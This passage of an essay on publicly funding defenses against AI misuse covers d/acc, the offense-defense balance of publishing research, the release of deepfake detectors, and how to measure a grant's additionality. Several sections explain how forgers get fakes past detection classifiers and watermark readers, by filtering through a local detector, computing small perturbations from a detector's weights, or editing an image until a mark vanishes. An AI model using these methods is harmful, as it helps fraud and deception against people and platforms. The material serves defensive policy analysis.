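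Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, popularized a version called d/acc in *My techno-optimism* (2023) and *d/acc* (2025). The name stands for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". Buterin adds the political condition that a defense shouldn't depend on the right people being in charge. A detector that only an intelligence agency can run might satisfy Bostrom but wouldn't meet this condition. Buterin also explains that such tools need subsidies because open software that nobody controls is hard to sell, and the projects that other software depends on often get the least money because few people notice them.

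*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling every developer becomes impractical as AI gets cheaper and more people can build it. Training GPT-3 cost an estimated $4.6 million or more in 2020, and two years later a company offered the same performance for a tenth of the price. The paper therefore calls on society to reduce the harm from capabilities that have already spread, and describes three ways to do so. In a fraud with a cloned voice, avoidance would mean making the attempt harder or riskier, for example by prosecuting fraudsters. Defense would mean stopping the attempt from succeeding, as a callback does. Remedy would mean limiting the damage afterwards, as Fideuram did by recovering part of its money.

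### Objections and newer work

AI safety researchers argued that if AI could surpass people at most tasks within a few years, there may be too little time to build the defenses, so governments would also have to slow the dangerous work. Buterin found this criticism especially compelling and answered with two measures, which he calls temporary stopgaps. The milder one is legal liability for harm done with AI, and the stronger one is a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two in an emergency.

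*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) doubts that defenses can be good enough, because they would have to work in every field where an attack could be catastrophic. This objection is strong for weapons of mass destruction, where one failure could be fatal, but much weaker for fraud, where a defense that prevents half of the losses is well worth having.

A more optimistic argument holds that faster progress in general favors defense. In the model in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), large organizations get new capabilities first and small ones get them *T* years later. Let *g* be the yearly growth of capabilities, and let *s* and *o* measure how readily science produces safe and offensive ones. Then

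safe capabilities / offensive capabilities = (*s*/*o*)(1 + *g*)ᵀ

Faster growth widens the large organizations' lead, which raises this ratio even if science produces far more offensive capabilities than safe ones. With 5% growth and a 20-year lag, the lead multiplies the ratio by about 2.7. If AI gives small groups immediate access to half of what they would otherwise wait for, the multiplier falls to about 1.5. The ratio also compares only what the two sides could do. Software maintainers had access to patches and AI tools in 2026, but most of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them were still unfixed.

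Another recent paper, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), models a regulator who limits how fast companies scale up a technology. It argues mainly that slower growth gives people time to learn whether the technology is harmful, and adds that it gives them time to develop remedies, which may be harder to find once the technology is in wide use. A research agency can't set such limits, but its detectors would stay useful longer if AI companies released new generators less often.

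Buterin wrote about control again in a December 2026 essay, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*. He rejected a plan in which a supposedly safe company would gain a decisive lead, and favored distributed defenses and international oversight.

### Four premises behind public funding

Whichever version a funder prefers, the case for paying for a defense depends on four premises:

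1. The money brings the defense forward in time.
2. The defense helps defenders more than attackers.
3. The defense stays useful longer than it takes to deploy.
4. Someone deploys it.

If any of the four is false, the program achieves little, however well it does on the others. If each had a 70% chance of being true, independently of the rest, the chance that all four were true would be 24%.

Detectors in particular can become outdated quickly. DARPA's SemaFor program ended in September 2024, and a contract to look for markets for its tools was not signed until eight months later. In the SAFE video challenge, a detector published in 2024 performed far worse than the best new ones a year later. Government agencies may have received SemaFor's tools much earlier, but a company that waited for the commercial version would probably have had to retrain it before using it. Some public education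 also loses its effect over time. The effect of the game *Bad News* had faded after two months when players got no reminders.

The reverse image search in the European verification plugin has lasted much longer because it doesn't depend on how someone made a fake. Signed metadata and software patches also age slowly. The C2PA standard for signed metadata dates from 2021 and is still worth adopting.

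Sandberg cites three conditions that make a technological fix more likely to work, and they help explain which defenses people deployed. The fix should act directly on the cause of the problem, people should be able to agree on whether it worked, and it should improve an existing standard technology. A patch meets all three. The plugin roughly does, since it automated searches journalists were already doing in their browsers. A campaign to make the public more skeptical doesn't clearly meet any of them, because its effect is indirect, researchers dispute how to measure it, and there is no standard method to improve.

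Organizations need a reason to install even a good fix. Buterin suggests making the owners of equipment liable if an AI takes it over and does serious harm with it. That would give a power company a reason to install patches, whereas a research grant to the patch's developer doesn't. Lawmakers would probably need to make exceptions for equipment that has no available fix.

### When a defense helps attackers

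Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, offer the most useful way to test whether published research favors defense. They ask whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway, can use it, and can turn defensive knowledge into an attack. They also ask how many more people would work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how hard it would be to spread.

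By this test, disclosing a software flaw usually favors defense. Attackers may find the flaw themselves, developers can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates can distribute it. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with an early case in which criminals faked a chief executive's voice on the phone. This worked because people recognize each other by voice, a useful habit that a software patch can't change. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does more to help misuse than to prevent it in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than in computer security. The difference has narrowed since 2020 because AI now finds software flaws faster than maintainers can fix them.

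Among attackers, publication most helps those who are skilled enough to use a result but couldn't have produced it themselves. A fraud ring that has downloaded a voice model probably can't train its own detector, but it can easily run its recordings through a free one and keep those that pass. An intelligence service can train its own detector to test its fakes against, so a public detector may help ordinary criminals more than it helps hostile states.

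Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover in 2019 to write fake news articles, partly so that they could study how to detect them. When they ran its articles through a detector and kept only those that passed, the remaining articles were harder to detect. The detector did better after the researchers trained it on many of these articles. The forger could therefore make detection harder without improving the generator, while the defender needed a supply of the new fakes. Real forgers don't provide samples, so a platform has to find some of the fakes by other means before it can retrain its detector.

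A forger who can run a detector at home can easily select fakes that pass it. The winner of the SAFE video challenge caught 84% of untouched fakes and missed 16%. If each attempt had the same chance of passing, a forger would need about six attempts on average to get a clip past that detector. A platform using the same detector and threshold would then miss every clip selected this way, unless later processing changed the clip's score. A second, private detector with the same accuracy but unrelated errors would still catch 84% of those clips. Real detectors make some of the same mistakes, so the true figure would be lower.

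In SAFE's audio challenge, the winning detector caught 67% of the processed recordings but only 39% of the disguised ones, even though the organizers had tuned the disguises against their own detectors, not the winning team's. Noise and echo that would hinder any detector may explain part of the drop. Still, the result suggests that a forger can practice on one detector and get past another, so keeping a detector secret gives only partial protection.

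Besides filtering, a forger who has the detector's code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can calculate which small changes to a picture would lower the detector's score most, or retrain the generator to produce pictures that score low from the start. A forger who can only submit pictures and read the results has to find such changes by trial and error.

Publishing other defenses reveals less to attackers. Publishing the rules for signed metadata doesn't give a forger anyone's private key, and publishing a patch mainly endangers people who haven't installed it. Watermarks are more exposed, because anyone who can use a watermark reader can edit a picture until the reader stops finding the mark. Yet fact-checkers need the same reader, and the European code of practice gives them free access to such tools. This is probably the right choice, but companies should watch for accounts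 that repeatedly submit the same picture with small changes.

Defensive programs also pay for research on attacks, as DARPA did in SemaFor and NIST does in its GenAI contests. This makes tests more realistic, but a funder should decide who will receive the resulting generators before the work starts. Grover is an awkward precedent because its creators eventually released the whole model.

### Open, delayed or restricted release

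The debate over release began in earnest in 2019, when OpenAI withheld the larger versions of its text generator GPT-2 for several months because of possible misuse. Critics, borrowing mostly from computer security, argued that attackers could easily build their own model, that defenders needed access to the actual model to prepare, and that secrecy rarely protects anyone for long. Two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 to show how easy it was.

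Shevlane and Dafoe reply that people who make such arguments tend to consider only the most capable attackers, when many others couldn't have replicated the model. They also reject the argument that somebody else will soon publish the same thing, because every researcher could use it to excuse any release. They want researchers to ask what would happen if the whole field followed the same policy.

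When a detector is open, outsiders can check its error rates, a small newsroom can use it without a contract, and other people can maintain it after the grant ends. Restricting access limits these benefits, and restrictions can easily cover more than they need to, as with the British Home Office's unpublished test results.

A program can also release different parts of its work on different terms. According to Shevlane and Dafoe, code matters most to less skilled users, and trained weights to people who can't afford to train a model. A team could therefore publish its method and error rates immediately, offer the current detector as an online service, and release the weights once it has a replacement. The service could require registration, as the European plugin does for its synthetic-image detectors, and give a rough verdict instead of an exact score.

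These limits would slow down a forger who needs thousands of attempts to adjust a fake gradually, but would do little to stop one who makes several fakes and keeps those that pass. If one clip in six passes, a limit of 20 checks a day still lets the forger find about three that pass each day. A platform should therefore keep at least one detector that outsiders can't query, even if it also supports a public one.

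Delaying public release suits an agency whose tool has a few known users, such as police laboratories, because they can use it while everyone else waits. Journalists work in thousands of organizations and need a tool immediately, so delay doesn't suit tools made for them. The case for open release is strongest for repair tools such as those from the AI Cyber Challenge, because their patches remove the weakness however skilled the attacker is.

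Letting each team decide whether to publish its tool is risky, even if every team means well. If five teams hold similar tools and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging its tool safe to publish, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 41%. Sandberg points out that the same arithmetic favors protective research. If five funders each have a 40% chance of recognizing a good project, the chance that at least one pays for it is 92%. It therefore makes sense for several funders to choose projects independently but share a release policy, which they can write into their contracts.

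### A worked estimate

An evaluator can combine the four premises in a simple formula:

value = yearly benefit at full use × share of users reached × years of useful life left after deployment × additionality

The yearly benefit should be net of any help the defense gives attackers. Additionality is the share of the result due to the public money. The table applies the formula to a detector and a provenance standard, using invented numbers.

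| Invented input | Detector | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly benefit at full use | $100m | $50m |
| Share of users reached | 40% | 30% |
| Total useful life | 18 months | 10 years |
| Time to deploy | 12 months | 4 years |
| Useful life left | 0.5 years | 6 years |
| Additionality | 50% | 25% |
| **Value** | **$10m** | **$22.5m** |
| Public cost | $10m | $10m |

The detector is worth twice as much per year and reaches more users, but its benefits barely cover its cost because two-thirds of its life passes before anyone uses it. The next table shows the results of changing one assumption at a time.

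| Change | Detector | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment takes six months longer | $0 | $20.6m |
| Deployment takes six months less | $20m | $24.4m |
| Each reaches twice as many users | $20m | $45m |
| Updates keep the detector useful for 36 months | $40m | $22.5m |
| The standard's additionality is only 10% | $10m | $9m |

Only the last two changes reverse the ranking. With updates costing less than about $7.8 million, the detector would give more value per dollar, so a maintenance budget can be worth more than a better detector. A six-month delay would eliminate the detector's value but reduce the standard's by less than a tenth.

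The standard stays ahead until its additionality falls to about 11%. If the standard has a useful life of six years, an additionality of 25% would mean that the grant brought it into use 18 months earlier than companies would have alone, and 11% would mean about eight months earlier. A figure as low as 11% is quite possible for a grant to develop such a standard, because C2PA started without a research grant. The figure might be much higher for a grant to help newsrooms or courts use one.

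The formula can also help in deciding whether to publish a tool. Suppose publishing the detector lets forgers defeat it three months sooner. Its remaining life would fall from six months to three, and its value from $10 million to $5 million. Publication would have to double the share of users reached, from 40% to 80%, to make up for the loss.

These estimates are crude. They assume that everyone starts using a tool on one day and that it becomes useless on another, whereas both usually happen gradually. The second table also holds additionality constant when deployment is delayed, although the delay would shorten the head start. An evaluator should use a range for each input and check whether the ranking changes.

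The yearly benefit is easiest to estimate for fraud, because losses are measured in money. Stopping one wire transfer at a New York bank saved about $2.85 million. There is no comparable figure for debunking a video or preventing a sexual deepfake. Better measures of resilience could help. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes defining the shocks a society should withstand, then identifying the capacities that matter, and only then designing indicators. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) extends the framework to companies and AI agents. These indicators would measure capacity rather than harm prevented, so an evaluator would still have to check that countries with better scores suffer less harm.

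### Why additionality is hard to establish

Now that companies invest in detectors, it is harder to claim that a public program produced detection work that would not have happened without it. Private support for new defensive companies has also grown. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization, interviewed Buterin in 2024 and reported that the startup incubator Entrepreneur First had launched a program inspired by his first essay.

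When companies and governments fund the same work, a successful product doesn't show which money mattered. Suppose a company plans to spend $2 million on a detector and then wins a $1 million grant. If it still spends $2 million in total, the grant saved the company $1 million but produced no extra detection research. If the grant persuades the company to start a riskier project, the grant may have produced more than $1 million of extra work. The funded project's accounts could look the same in both cases.

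Grant recipients have good reason to say that they couldn't have done the work without the grant, so asking them doesn't settle whether they needed it. Comparing them with researchers who weren't funded is also misleading. For example, the top two teams in the SAFE video challenge came from universities that had worked on MediFor. DARPA's money may have made them better, but DARPA may equally have picked laboratories that were already good.

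It is also hard to estimate how much sooner automatic flaw-finding arrived because of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge. The teams' systems relied on language models that companies were improving anyway, so an evaluator who credited DARPA with a year or so of progress might be giving it too much credit. The effect of the extra $1.4 million for work with outside users is easier to estimate, because an evaluator could check whether anyone else was about to report the same flaws.

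### Designs that would help

Comparing funded applicants with narrowly rejected ones removes much of the selection problem. If the cutoff is 80 points, a project that scored 81 and one that scored 79 are probably about equally good. Across many such pairs, the average later difference between funded and rejected projects is then mostly due to the grant. The evaluator should follow both groups for several years and count adoption by outside users rather than papers, since nearly every funded project can produce a paper.

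Suppose that eight of ten projects that barely won funding lead to a tool that outsiders use regularly, and that five of ten projects that barely missed it do too. The grant would seem to raise the chance of adoption by 30 percentage points, much less than the 80% success rate a funder might report. But with so few projects, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to about 70 points. With 100 projects in each group, the range would narrow to roughly 17 to 43 points.

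A single program is rarely that large. Britain's AI Security Institute shortlisted 82 applications for its systemic safety grants and funded 20, and only some of the applications were close to the cutoff. The European Commission received 22 proposals for its 2021 call on AI and disinformation. Funders would therefore have to keep their reviewers' scores, use similar definitions of adoption and pool results from many calls. They would also have to record whether rejected applicants found money elsewhere or used code that the funded teams had published. If that money came from a second public program, the comparison would understate what public funding achieved as a whole.

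A lottery among applicants with similar scores, like the partly random shortlisting that the institute had allowed for, would be more reliable. It would also be easy to justify when reviewers can't distinguish the proposals. A funder could still choose the best few projects itself and use the lottery only for those near the cutoff.

DARPA can't easily use either design, because it hires a handful of teams for each program. It could instead randomize which subjects it funds. Detectors work poorly in many languages that companies neglect, so a funder could list ten of these languages, choose five at random for the first round of grants and, two years later, test detectors in all ten. If accuracy improved equally in both groups, general progress would be the likely explanation.

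For a finished tool, the funder could randomize who gets it first. Twenty banks might receive a new tool for verifying payments in January and another 20 in July, and an evaluator could compare the two groups' losses during the first half of the year. Large frauds are rare, so the evaluator might also need to send harmless fake requests to both groups, with the banks' consent, and count how many employees approve them. The trial would measure how much the tool helps, but not whether it would have been built without public money.

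When randomization isn't possible, a funder can at least record predictions before making an award. It could ask independent experts when a comparable tool would appear without the grant, and ask companies in confidence what they plan to release. The answers would often be wrong, but they would not be influenced by hindsight, which can tempt people to claim that success was inevitable or that it depended entirely on the program.

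Buterin's "deep funding" would instead divide the credit among many contributors. Jurors judge which of two projects contributed more to a particular result, and AI models extend those judgments to comparisons the jurors don't have time to make. This could help with a tool like the plugin, which draws on three EU grants, AFP's own staff and several outside services. But the method doesn't measure additionality, because a project can deserve a large share of the credit even if somebody else would have done the same work a month later.

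Courts restored some of the grants that NSF terminated in April 2025 but not others, so evaluators could compare similar projects in the two groups to see which teams finished their tools, found other funders or gave up. The comparison would be imperfect, because the researchers who sued may differ from those who didn't, and losing a grant midway does more damage than never receiving one. But it could show how readily companies and charities replace lost public money.
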